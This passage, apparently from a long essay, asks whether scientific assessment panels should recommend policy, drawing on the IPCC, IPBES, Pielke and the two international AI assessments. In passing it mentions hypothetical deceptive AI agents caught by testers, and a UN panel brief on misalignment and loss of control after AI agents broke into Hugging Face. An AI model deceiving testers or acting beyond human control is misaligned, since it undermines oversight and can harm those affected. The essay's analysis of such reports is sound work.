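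The interviewees tended to agree that the formula makes the IPCC more legitimate. They also felt constrained by it when the findings clearly pointed to a particular action that they could not spell out. In the early years, scientists could believe that governments would act once the evidence was strong enough. After more than three decades of rising emissions, this is harder to believe, and some contributors now feel an urge to prescribe policies. Others wonder whether the group on physical science has finished its job and could stop.

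Bremer and Wagner call their work a pilot study, and its nine participants can't speak for the thousands of people who have worked on IPCC reports. Four of the nine had contributed to all six reports, and six were based in Europe. Five had worked on the physical science, which can show that emissions must fall but not whether a tax or a ban would reduce them more effectively. A government that has ignored strong evidence for thirty years may ignore a recommendation just as easily.

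The interviews also raised a harder problem, which is that IPCC authors prefer highly certain findings and tend to cut off the most extreme results when they combine climate models. That is careful science, but a government deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know about unlikely disasters. By leaving them out, the authors unintentionally make part of the government's decision about risk. An evidence-only panel can avoid this by reporting the extremes and how unlikely they seem, though it must then accept more argument over its text.

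### Relevant but neutral

In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (2017), the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown examine the IPCC's promise to be policy-relevant and policy-neutral but never policy-prescriptive. They conclude that the word "neutral" is "extremely misleading", and they think that misunderstandings of it have damaged the IPCC's work and image. They propose a narrower meaning that the IPCC could defend and that would match its practice.

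A finding's relevance to policy can conflict with its neutrality. In the invented case of the AI agents, the finding that outside testers caught half of the deceptive ones is relevant because it affects how attractive mandatory testing looks. Supporters of testing will probably quote it, and opponents will look for its weaknesses. A finding that made no policy look better or worse would be neutral, but no minister would need it. The same conflict lies behind the disputes over whether the IPCC's figures and scenarios favour particular policies.

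A panel can still be neutral in a more modest sense by applying the same standards to evidence for and against testing, and by declining to say how much delay is worth accepting to catch an agent. Havstad and Brown advise future bodies to choose their words carefully, and the UN AI Panel's mandate contains no promise of neutrality.

In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad ask why climate politics has stayed so far from climate science. They blame a failure to respect a trade-off between science's political authority and its autonomy. Scientists who want their conclusions to settle political questions can hardly expect politicians to leave science alone. Assessment that only reports evidence fits this trade-off quite well, provided its defenders don't also expect the facts to settle policy.

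### What a defender can still say

After these objections, a defender has to give up the claims that relevant findings are neutral and that strong evidence will eventually make governments act. The core of the position still holds, because governments with opposed goals need common facts to negotiate with, and no international panel has the standing to choose their goals. The defender can also accept most of Tol's criticism by asking panels to report how past policies turned out, including the failures.

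Reporting evidence on AI could include comparing the results of different policies as well as counting incidents. If some countries required three months of outside testing before release and others didn't, a panel could report how many deceptive agents reached the public in each group and how long releases took. It would have to explain how else the countries differed, but it could do all this without recommending a policy.

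Somebody would then still have to compare testing with the other measures. After 1990 the IPCC could leave policy to a negotiating committee, and a country like Britain has its own climate advisers to turn global findings into national proposals. Many countries have nobody to do this for AI. The IPCC's special committee had the same worry about climate when it said developing countries needed their own experts to evaluate response strategies.

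## The case for mapping options

An assessment panel can also compare the measures itself and leave only the choice to governments. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) gives a detailed plan for doing this, which they call the pragmatic-enlightened model. In *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a 2015 press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Edenhofer compares scientists to mapmakers who show several routes and politicians to navigators who pick one.

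### Why they reject the technocratic and decisionist models

In Habermas's technocratic model, experts choose both the goal and the means. Economists might weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided, conclude that warming should stop at 1.5 degrees, and propose a package that includes nuclear power, huge bioenergy plantations and ways of reflecting sunlight back into space. Politicians would only have to write it into law. Edenhofer and Kowarsch object that nobody can reach such a conclusion without ethical judgments, such as how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. If an assessment hides those judgments, politicians who already wanted the package can present it as something science requires. People who hold different values are then likely to reject the whole assessment, including its sound parts.

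In the decisionist model, politicians choose the goal and scientists work out how to reach it. This looks safer, but many of the words scientists need, such as "efficiency", "risk" and "development", contain value judgments as well as descriptions. An economist who calls one way of limiting warming to two degrees efficient has already decided which costs to count. The model also excludes scientists from discussing whether two degrees is the right goal, although they know a lot that is relevant. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think the IPCC's 2007 report mostly followed this model, since it examined ways of cutting emissions without recommending how far to cut them.

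They are more sympathetic to Habermas's pragmatic model, in which experts, politicians and the public discuss goals and means together. But they complain that its supporters mostly describe who should take part and how, and say much less about what researchers can add to the discussion or why anyone should trust research that has values built into it.

### Dewey's five steps

To fill this gap, Edenhofer and Kowarsch turn to the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey treated ideas of every kind, including moral ones, as proposals for solving a problem, and thought people should judge them by what happens when someone acts on them. An inquiry in his sense has five steps:

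1. People notice that something is wrong.
2. They analyse the problem and its causes, and describe what a solution would have to achieve.
3. They propose means of achieving it.
4. They work out the consequences of each of the means, including harm and benefits to other things they care about. They then revise the means and, if necessary, the goals.
5. After acting, they check what really happened and revise again.

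This process differs from ordinary planning at step four. A planner usually takes the goal as given and looks for the best way to reach it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think a goal can't justify the means in this way, because people don't know whether a goal is worth pursuing until they know what pursuing it involves. Suppose a family wants to buy a house with a garden and finds that the only ones it can afford are two hours from work. The commute may well change how much the family wants a garden.

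Goals can also be means to something else. People want to keep warming below two degrees to avoid droughts, floods and other damage, so revising that limit is less strange.

Goals that are open to revision can still be used to judge consequences, because people don't revise them all at once. The family judges the garden by what it would do to their evenings, and might on another day reconsider how much they value their evenings. When goals conflict, though, research alone can't determine how much weight each should get. Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave that weighing to fair democratic procedures.

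They also argue that value-laden research can be reliable if its conclusions keep proving sound when people apply them to similar problems. This is convincing for something like a carbon tax, which many countries have tried. It is less convincing for a world three degrees warmer, since nobody has lived in one and a panel mapping it would depend much more on models.

### How bioenergy could reopen the two-degree goal

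In the paper's main example, which is hypothetical, the objectives are to keep warming below two degrees and to do so as cheaply as possible. Governments choose carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. At first this seems to work, because energy companies switch to the cheapest low-carbon sources, including a great deal of bioenergy (energy from crops, wood and other plant matter).

The researchers then trace further consequences. Growing that much fuel takes a lot of land. If farmers clear forests to grow fuel crops or displaced food crops, emissions rise and cancel some of the benefit. Burning less coal and oil makes the air cleaner and may make energy supplies more secure. But fuel crops compete with food crops, so food may become more expensive.

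Now that the researchers know bioenergy raises food prices, they have to add food security to the objectives, which did not originally include it, and the public has to weigh them again. If food prices rose by 15 per cent, to take an invented figure, a family that spends half its income on food would lose 7.5 per cent of its income, while one that spends a tenth would lose 1.5 per cent. Governments could limit bioenergy and pay more for other ways of keeping warming to two degrees, or they could allow it and compensate poor households. They could also decide that two degrees is too strict. The researchers would show what each choice involves, and society would have to ask, in PIK's words, "what price it is willing to pay".

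Supporters of strict climate goals may suspect that revisiting a goal in light of side effects is a way to weaken it, since opponents can point to some side effect of every policy, but side effects can also be good. The health benefits of cleaner air, for example, might persuade a government to cut emissions faster than planned. A better objection is that goals are useful partly because they are fixed. Investors build wind farms and factories on the assumption that governments will keep to their targets, and nearly 200 governments would find it very hard to agree on a new limit if they reopened the old one. The side effects therefore have to be large to justify the disruption of reopening a goal.

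### Framing, exploring and reviewing

An assessment on this model has three stages. In the first, researchers define the problem together with the people it affects. If they disagree about what the problem is, the assessment should describe the rival views and the arguments for each. In climate policy, for instance, Edenhofer and Kowarsch mention people who put economic growth and individual liberty first, people who hope for green growth, and people who want rich economies to shrink. Each group would start from different objectives.

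Next the researchers list possible policies and trace their consequences, some in numbers and some in words. They need outsiders here too, because energy modellers might never think of food prices, while a farmers' organisation or an aid agency would probably raise them at the first meeting.

The public then debates the results and governments choose a policy, both outside the assessment. That policy will rarely match any of the mapped paths exactly. In the last stage, after the policy has taken effect, researchers check what it did and use the findings in the next assessment. Tol accuses the IPCC of avoiding this work, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch agree that it is badly underdeveloped. They note that researchers still poorly understand the effects of existing climate policies, and that some governments strongly oppose having them evaluated.

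They also say that the IPCC's group on limiting climate change already follows the model to some extent. Its 2011 report on renewable energy set out several disputed views of bioenergy and some consequences of each. Its 2014 report compared different levels of ambition without recommending one, and included a chapter on ethics. Edenhofer co-chaired the group at the time, so he is partly judging his own work. They say the reports still lack a side-by-side description of worlds that are 1.5, 2 and 3.5 degrees warmer, with the costs, climate damage and side effects of each, and they would like a future report to include one. They think the IPCC would have to merge the group with the one that studies the impacts of warming to do this properly.

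### Why show several paths if one looks best?

Someone who prefers the technocratic model could accept everything so far and still object that, if research can evaluate goals as well as means, researchers could find the best path and tell governments to take it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch give three reasons for showing several paths anyway.

One argument for mapping options is that nobody can identify the best path without exploring the others thoroughly, because the criteria for "best" may change along the way, as they did when food prices became a concern. That is true, but it only shows that researchers must examine several paths, not that they must publish more than one.

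Another reason to map the options is uncertainty. Proponents think it is virtually impossible to establish objectively which path is best for a problem as large and long-lasting as climate change. If researchers publish the alternatives along with what they don't know about each, people can at least argue about them constructively. This is a better reason than the previous one, and it applies more strongly the less the experts know.

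The last reason is political. A minister given only one path can say that science leaves no choice, but a minister given several has to defend the choice and can't use disagreement among scientists as an excuse for avoiding it. This would hold even if the researchers were sure which path was best. However, the paper offers no evidence for this prediction about how politicians behave, and a minister could still quote the one convenient path and ignore the rest.

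### Two kinds of mapmaker

Some people who favour mapping options hope that the map itself can be free of values. Scientists would describe the effects of each policy, and politicians alone would supply the values. This is the same division as in the decisionist model, except that scientists describe several means instead of one.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch don't believe a neutral map exists, because they think facts and values are always entangled. Their mapmaker admits this and puts the competing values on the map. In the earlier example of discounting future climate damage, a neutral mapmaker would choose a standard discount rate and report one figure for damage. Theirs would report figures for a low rate and a high one, explain that the lower rate gives more weight to people not yet born, and show which policies look attractive at each. Edenhofer and Kowarsch criticise economists who treat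 a single discount rate as fixed.

The same applies to the invented options map for AI agents. It also shows which priorities favour which measure, whereas a neutral map would list only what mandatory testing and incident reporting achieve.

Showing values in this way lets readers who disagree with one set of values use the rest of the map. It does not make the map neutral, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch say themselves. Critics charge that the choice of what to include and how to present it still steers readers.

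### Pielke's honest broker

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, made a related case in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later summary of the book, describes four roles that scientists can play. In the case of the AI agents they would look roughly like this:

- A pure scientist publishes the trial results and takes no part in what follows. Pielke doubts that anybody really does this for long.
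- A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision makers. A minister asks what share of deceptive agents the testers caught, and the arbiter says about half.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, by arguing for mandatory testing.
- An honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify the choice or widen it, by explaining how testing compares with incident reporting and perhaps by suggesting a measure that nobody had considered, such as compulsory insurance.

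Pielke considers open advocacy essential to democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate," who argues for a policy while pretending only to report the science. For example, a scientist who wants mandatory testing might tell the minister only about the cases that testers caught.

The roles partly reflect different ideas of democracy. According to a review in American Scientist, Pielke names one after James Madison and the other after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In the Madisonian view, scientists join the contest between interest groups like anybody else and use their knowledge to help one side. In Schattschneider's view, experts clarify the options for the people who decide, as honest brokers do.

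Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites such as Expedia, which list the flights and leave the choice to the traveller. Someone who searches for flights to Rome will find many ways to get there, but Edenhofer would want them to learn enough about the cost, heat and crowds to wonder whether to go at all. He and Kowarsch say their model goes beyond Pielke's because what people learn about the means can lead them to reconsider the goal. Pielke's account allows a broker to include different goals among the options, but he doesn't build the assessment around doing so.

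Edenhofer and Kowarsch write that researchers shouldn't broker a compromise between political positions, which is a job for politicians. Pielke doesn't ask his honest broker to do that either, so they differ less over the word "broker" than it may seem.

They do disagree about how often someone should map the options. Pielke thinks honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for example when advocacy groups between them already cover the whole range of options. When brokers are needed, he thinks committees should do the job, since individuals have biases and few know everything that matters. Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend mapping for large environmental assessments in general. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke accused the IPCC itself of stealth advocacy. His book came out before the 2011 and 2014 reports that Edenhofer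 and Kowarsch cite as examples of mapping, so they could both be right.

### An options map for nature, water and food

IPBES, the biodiversity panel, published one of the largest recent options maps in December 2024. This map, *The Interlinkages Among Biodiversity, Water, Food and Health* (2025), usually known as the nexus assessment, covers the links between the four subjects in its title and climate change. According to IPBES's *Tackle Together Five Interlinked Global Crises* (2024), 165 experts from 57 countries worked on the assessment for three years.

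The IPBES Nexus Assessment examines 71 "response options", or possible actions and policies. It sorts them into ten categories, such as restoring ecosystems, reducing pollution and changing what people consume. They include rewilding, offshore wind power and universal health coverage. IPBES calls them "a menu of options" and notes that some won't suit every country.

The authors scored each option separately for its effect on biodiversity, water, food, health and climate change. They reviewed the evidence on several criteria for each of the five subjects and averaged the results on a scale from -3 (most harmful) to +3 (most beneficial). A chart shows the averages as circles, blue for benefits and red for harm, with larger circles for stronger effects. Where the evidence conflicted or didn't exist, they printed "inconclusive" or "no evidence" instead of a score.

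The chart shows which options help in one place and harm in another. IPBES gives offshore wind power and dams as examples of measures that can have unintended side effects if governments carry them out carelessly. Averaging loses some information, though. If an option scored +3 on one criterion for biodiversity and -1 on another, the chart would show a mild benefit and hide the harm.

Most of the circles in the chart are blue. IPBES describes the 71 options as representative but not exhaustive, so the chart doesn't show how other measures would have scored.

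The nexus assessment treats goals differently from the pragmatic-enlightened model. It shows how the 71 options would support the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the 23 targets of the global biodiversity framework, and the Paris Agreement, but it doesn't evaluate whether any of those goals should change. Conflicts between goals are easier to see in the assessment's review of 186 future scenarios. IPBES reports that focusing only on climate change can harm biodiversity and food, because climate measures compete with them for land. Edenhofer and Kowarsch describe the same conflict for bioenergy.

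Governments approved the summary and accepted the chapters at a meeting in Windhoek, Namibia, on 16 December 2024. Of the 147 governments then in IPBES, 97 had registered for the meeting. *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024), by IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, describes delegates going through the text sentence by sentence, working into the night and taking twice the planned time. They argued most about meat consumption, armed conflict and farm subsidies, and spent a lot of time on the response options. Some delegates worried that the process had weakened the main messages (IISD, 2024).

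Mapping options may not keep the political advantages of an evidence-only assessment. A country that exports beef can fairly easily approve a sentence about how many coral species are in danger, but it has much more reason to resist a chart that gives high scores to eating less meat, even if nobody is recommending it.

### Cost, too many paths and readers who want an answer

Edenhofer and Kowarsch call mapping "an immense and time-consuming effort" and want universities to give researchers credit for it. The nexus assessment drew on 6,500 publications and still had gaps where no evidence existed. Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest that assessment bodies coordinate smaller studies in advance to fill such gaps.

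They argue that even rough estimates are useful, citing the economist Paul Krugman on the mapping of Africa. Early European mapmakers filled in the interior from travellers' tales, which were often wrong but contained some real information. As standards rose, mapmakers stopped accepting such reports and left the interior blank, so for a time the maps showed less than before. Readers may mistake rough estimates for firm findings, so a panel that uses them needs to mark them clearly.

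There are also too many possible paths. With 71 options there are 2,485 possible pairs alone, and combinations matter because one measure can change the effect of another. In one of four case studies IPBES uses to illustrate this, California banned the burning of rice straw because the smoke was harming people's lungs. Farmers flooded their fields in winter to rot the straw instead, which created habitat for migrating birds and salmon. Scoring the burning ban on its own would have missed that benefit.

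Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose mapping only a few paths that represent the main rival positions, and choosing them together with policymakers and the people affected. They recognize the danger in choosing the paths, and quote Schattschneider's remark that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Involving more people spreads that power, but a position that none of them holds can still be left out.

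The last difficulty is that many readers don't want a map of the options. In October 2025, governments discussed the nexus assessment and a companion IPBES report at a scientific meeting of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in Panama City. In *CBD*, an account for the Third World Network, Lim (2025) reports that Argentina called the two assessments unbalanced and too policy-prescriptive. Other governments supported them but asked for concise messages or practical guidance that they could turn into national policy. Delegates couldn't agree on whether to "welcome" the assessments or merely "take note of" them, and settled only three of the ten paragraphs in their draft decision.

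A panel that maps options can face complaints that it has prescribed too much and that it has given too little help. Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect some resistance from politicians who have already made up their minds. They still think mapping is worthwhile because most policymakers and members of the public don't yet know much about the options, and at least some of them are willing to learn. Proposals from different studies are also very hard to compare without a large assessment that uses the same measures throughout.

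That answer fits the politicians who don't want to learn better than it fits the ministry with two people working on climate, which may want to learn but lacks the time. The most useful part of a map for that ministry is probably the sentence matching each option to the priorities it suits. A national adviser such as the Climate Change Committee could also use the map to recommend a policy for its own country.

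Mapping the options is sometimes the wrong kind of advice. Pielke notes that an expert's role is very different when a tornado is approaching than when a country is setting abortion policy. People in the tornado's path all want to survive, so an expert who knows where the shelter is should tell them to go there. Disagreements about abortion are mostly about values, and no expert can settle them. International assessments usually deal with problems somewhere in between, and the case for mapping is strongest where governments disagree about goals and still have time to compare the options.

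## What the two international AI assessments say about policy today

Governments want very different things from AI, so they should gain a lot from seeing their policy options side by side. Neither of the two international AI assessments presents the options this way yet. The experts who write them promise not to recommend policies and mostly keep that promise, though several passages come close to recommending one.

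The older assessment is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. The report covers the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and the known safeguards, but it makes no policy recommendations.

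Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel's 40 members first met in March 2026. Their preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) came out on 1 July and covers jobs, schools, farming, languages and human rights as well as safety. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. The first full annual report should be ready for a UN meeting on AI in New York in May 2027.

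The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and treats chemical and biological misuse as outside the mandate wherever the military is involved. Governments will need other sources of advice on some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, August 2025 |
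| Writers | Independent experts led by Bengio | 40 experts with three-year appointments from the General Assembly |
| Governments' part in drafting | Comments through an advisory panel | No formal part |
| Last word on the text | The writers | The panel's members |
| Government approval | None | None |
| Support | The UK's AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat | UN secretariat, with donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

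The Safety Report also collects comments from outside reviewers, including AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and research groups such as RAND. The UN panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for its later reports.

### Who has the last word

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, but they don't approve the text of either AI assessment. At the July launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP pointed out that the IPCC had also started by explaining the science, and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that people who knew the IPCC had advised the panel to separate science from policy cleanly. He said that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. He said that making recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized".

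This is close to the decisionist model, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch's objection to that model also applies here, because words such as "risk" and "harm" involve value judgments even when governments are excluded.

Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, has a more practical worry about the AI panel's rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, all the member governments meet to set the rules on conflicts of interest, reviewing drafts and settling disagreements. Governments couldn't agree on such rules for the AI panel and passed a vague resolution instead, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write and apply the rules. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly at big American technology companies. Oweke thinks the panel's authority will depend on how openly it writes and applies its rules. He also notes that its short thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny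 than its annual reports.

Keeping governments out also means that none of them has to endorse the findings. The United States backed the first edition of the Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against the UN panel in the General Assembly, and the United States called the panel a "significant overreach". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called it a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel*.

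The American position matters because, by the panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and its institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they represent only themselves. An approval procedure like the IPCC's might not have won American support, since the United States took part in the IPCC's process in 2018 and still refused to endorse its findings on 1.5 degrees.

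### Reporting, listing and favouring

Much of the preliminary report gives only findings. For example, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent compared with other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, but it doesn't say which country's institutions are better.

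Elsewhere the panel says that countries lacking AI expertise could set up safety institutes, send regulators to work alongside technical staff, or pair their universities with stronger ones. It mostly says that such measures "may help". The panel is more informative about how to improve AI testing, because it mentions drawbacks. More realistic tests cost more to build, and outside evaluators can look inside a company's model only if the company lets them.

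The closest thing to an options map is a table comparing four ways of releasing a model, from a company keeping it to itself to anyone being able to join in developing it. The panel rates how much control each arrangement gives to outsiders and how well the developer can prevent misuse. The closed model scores highest on preventing misuse, though the panel calls its prevention "currently insufficient", and the open ones score almost nothing. A government that fears depending on foreign companies could reasonably choose differently from one that fears cyberattacks. The panel leaves that choice to the reader, and the table has no column for cost.

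In some other passages, the panel clearly favours a measure or a direction:

- AI that acts on its own is "a step change that demands action".
- "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems".
- Banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health care, and would not protect adults.
- "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture".
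- A platform at the United Nations is "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists.

These statements differ in how close they come to recommending a policy. "Demands action" is strong language but doesn't name an action. The sentence about minors gives two real disadvantages of a ban and no advantages, even though the panel describes, on the same page, a 14-year-old who killed himself after an intense exchange with a chatbot. A fair comparison would include how many such cases a ban might prevent.

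The sentence on system architecture means that governments should regulate how platforms target and amplify content, and worry less about individual posts. Ressa called it the report's "strongest directional claim" at the launch, so the panel knows that it favours a policy direction. Some evidence supports it. In one set of experiments, further training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, which suggests that design decisions matter a great deal. But that doesn't show that regulating design works better than moderating content, and no experiment could show that this policy shift is more urgent than, say, one in biosecurity.

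The panel hedges its sentence about the UN platform more carefully, and it first reviews the existing summits and standards bodies, finding each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". But it lists no disadvantages of a UN platform, and it starts from the stated premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for such risks. The panel has an obvious reason to think so, because it is a UN body with a UN secretariat. The United States, which voted against the panel, would probably want to see that premise defended.

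The panel is also inconsistent about how much it knows. It writes that most of the instruments needed to govern AI already exist and that the open question is how to apply them, but later says the evidence that governance instruments work in practice "remains thin". Without good evidence of how well the instruments work, it is hard to see how the panel can know that most of the necessary ones exist.

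The Safety Report usually describes policies without ranking them. The 2026 edition reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2025, and that most efforts to manage the risks are still voluntary. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the report, said that each section ends by "making some nods to policy". She also praised the report for stopping short of advice, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

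At the same session, Bengio said that a step was missing between the report and political decisions. Scientists, economists and others could set out reasonable options and the expected consequences of each: "You could do this, you could do nothing." They would not choose among them, because policymaking involves tensions between values that scientists shouldn't settle. His proposal is very close to options mapping, and he is the person best placed to bring it into both assessments.

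### The September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a small step in that direction with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel released an unedited version on 21 September 2026, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The brief concerns the Hugging Face break-in, in which no person directed the agents' individual steps.

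The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it writes that no reliable estimate of the likelihood of the worst outcomes exists. It still takes a modestly precautionary position, telling governments not to relax just because nobody can show that a disaster is likely. It doesn't tell them how much they should give up to guard against one.

The panel says it is reviewing approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible remedies and making no recommendations. These approaches include reporting incidents, letting outsiders examine systems, and using several layers of safeguards in case one fails. The panel also discusses making companies pay for the damage they cause. It says this would give companies a reason to prevent harm, but courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and some losses might be too large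 for one company to cover.

This is a proper discussion of an option, but the choice of comparisons already suggests an answer, since aviation and nuclear power are among the industries that governments regulate most heavily. The finding that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern also suggests one, because it makes shared reporting look almost unavoidable. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further in its press release, suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the idea behind the UN Security Council.

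UN communications made the advice sound firmer. The UN News story on Global Issues presented Qinghua Lu's remark about adapting safeguards as a call by the whole panel.

Similarly, in July, UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) presented the preliminary report as "scientific evidence and options". Guterres introduced it to the press with the message "do not wait", then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, followed with an explainer, *AI explained*, subtitled "Why the world needs to act now".

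### Critics who want a different frame

The sharpest critics object to how the panel describes the problem. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects first to its definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning developers or objectives. Salvaggio argues that policies based on this definition will overlook the people responsible for the systems.

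The argument is probably too strong. The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023, so the change began before the panel existed. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel also writes elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm in information and persuasion. That statement is in a bullet point on page 38, though, and a lawyer drafting a bill is more likely to copy the definition.

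Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, raise a similar objection to the September brief. They think the panel treated a familiar failure of corporate security as a mystery about what AI agents want. They also criticise the panel for describing the agents' behaviour with words such as "cheat" and "sacrifice", despite its disclaimer that these words don't imply human-like minds.

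How a government describes the incident affects what it does next. The natural response is research on training and control if the main problem is that training gives agents the wrong goals, and legal liability for the company if the main problem is its carelessness. In its press release, the panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, then calls the way current training shapes agents' goals the "more insidious and grave concern". Tucker and colleagues would reverse that order. The facts of the incident support both accounts, so which to put first depends partly on which future harms one thinks matter most.

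Other critics wanted recommendations. In July, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticized the panel for identifying the concentration of computing power and data in a few companies without recommending reforms to redistribute control. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, asked what the report "suggest[s] we do", and answered with the report's list of age checks, limits on features for minors and legal incentives. The panel had described the first two as subjects of debate among regulators. At least some readers therefore take a list of measures as advice, whatever the panel's mandate is.

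### What governments have done with the reports

The preliminary report's obvious audience was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. On the second day, panel member Sonia Livingstone presented findings on AI-made sexual images of children, as Johnson (2026) reported in *When AI hurts people, who’s to blame?*. The co-chairs' summary includes protecting children and closing the gaps between countries in access to AI among its recurring themes.

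This is weak evidence of uptake. The panel published its report only five days before the meeting, which left delegations little time to change their positions, and governments had been discussing these themes at the UN for years. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the Dialogue as "informed by" the report. The report did come first, but that doesn't show that anybody negotiated differently because of it. No law, treaty or budget has so far clearly come from the panel's work, which is unsurprising five months after a preliminary report.

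The UN panel is the most visible user of the Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition for several of its central points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and the dilemma governments face when evidence arrives too late to act on. Because the panel draws on the Safety Report and the two groups share a chair, their agreement is less convincing than it would be if they had reached the same conclusions separately.

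### A chair who also campaigns

Bengio has strong public views about AI policy. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025, while chairing the Safety Report, he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. At the July launch he told reporters that he and Ressa are both active in policy discussions outside the panel, because scientists' voices matter.

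He doesn't hide any of this, so he isn't a "stealth issue advocate" in Pielke's sense. But governments that disagree with his campaigning may distrust him as chair, or his views may affect the text without anyone intending it. His authority is probably greatest over the Safety Report, where he leads the writers who make the final decisions on the text. On the UN panel he is one of 40 members and shares the chair.

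Bengio said in New Delhi that everybody can be biased, and that he is. His answer is that scientists should write down only what they are sure of and work in groups that catch each other's mistakes. Ressa made a similar point about the UN panel, saying that 40 people who have to agree drift towards the centre and away from the most alarming claims. She called the report the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

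These checks should work well against false or exaggerated statements. They do much less about the choice of subject, because a group can verify every sentence in a brief without asking why it covers this incident and not another. The panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, Bengio's main concern. Its strongest policy claim concerns platforms and persuasion, which has been Ressa's subject for a decade, though she credited other members with that section. Both subjects are important enough that a panel with different chairs might have chosen them too.

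The UN Scientific Panel on AI hasn't explained how it picks its topics, so outsiders can't tell whether its choices are independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made this complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the launch. They said they didn't doubt the members' integrity, but that the report's priorities mirrored the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They also thought the panel had smoothed over its disagreements, since the report describes a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, although the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well.

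Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed creating the panel, so this criticism comes from a supporter of the idea. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method for choosing topics and settling disputes, along with every member's financial and professional interests. They would add a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules about when members must step aside. Members could still campaign under these proposals, but a government could check whether a chair's opinions had affected the panel's choice of topics.

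## Does recommending cost an assessment its credibility?

Bengio warned in July that recommendations would make the UN AI Panel's work "very politicized". Many scientists share this fear and expect that if they tell people what to do, some will stop believing them about the facts. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) noted that both sides of this debate relied more on assumptions and anecdotes than on evidence.

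Researchers have since tested this fear on members of the public, and it looks exaggerated for most kinds of advice. The evidence on governments is less reassuring. An assessment often needs governments to sign it as well as trust it, and researchers can't randomly assign them to read different reports, so what we know comes from a few disputes.

### An invented scientist and six statements

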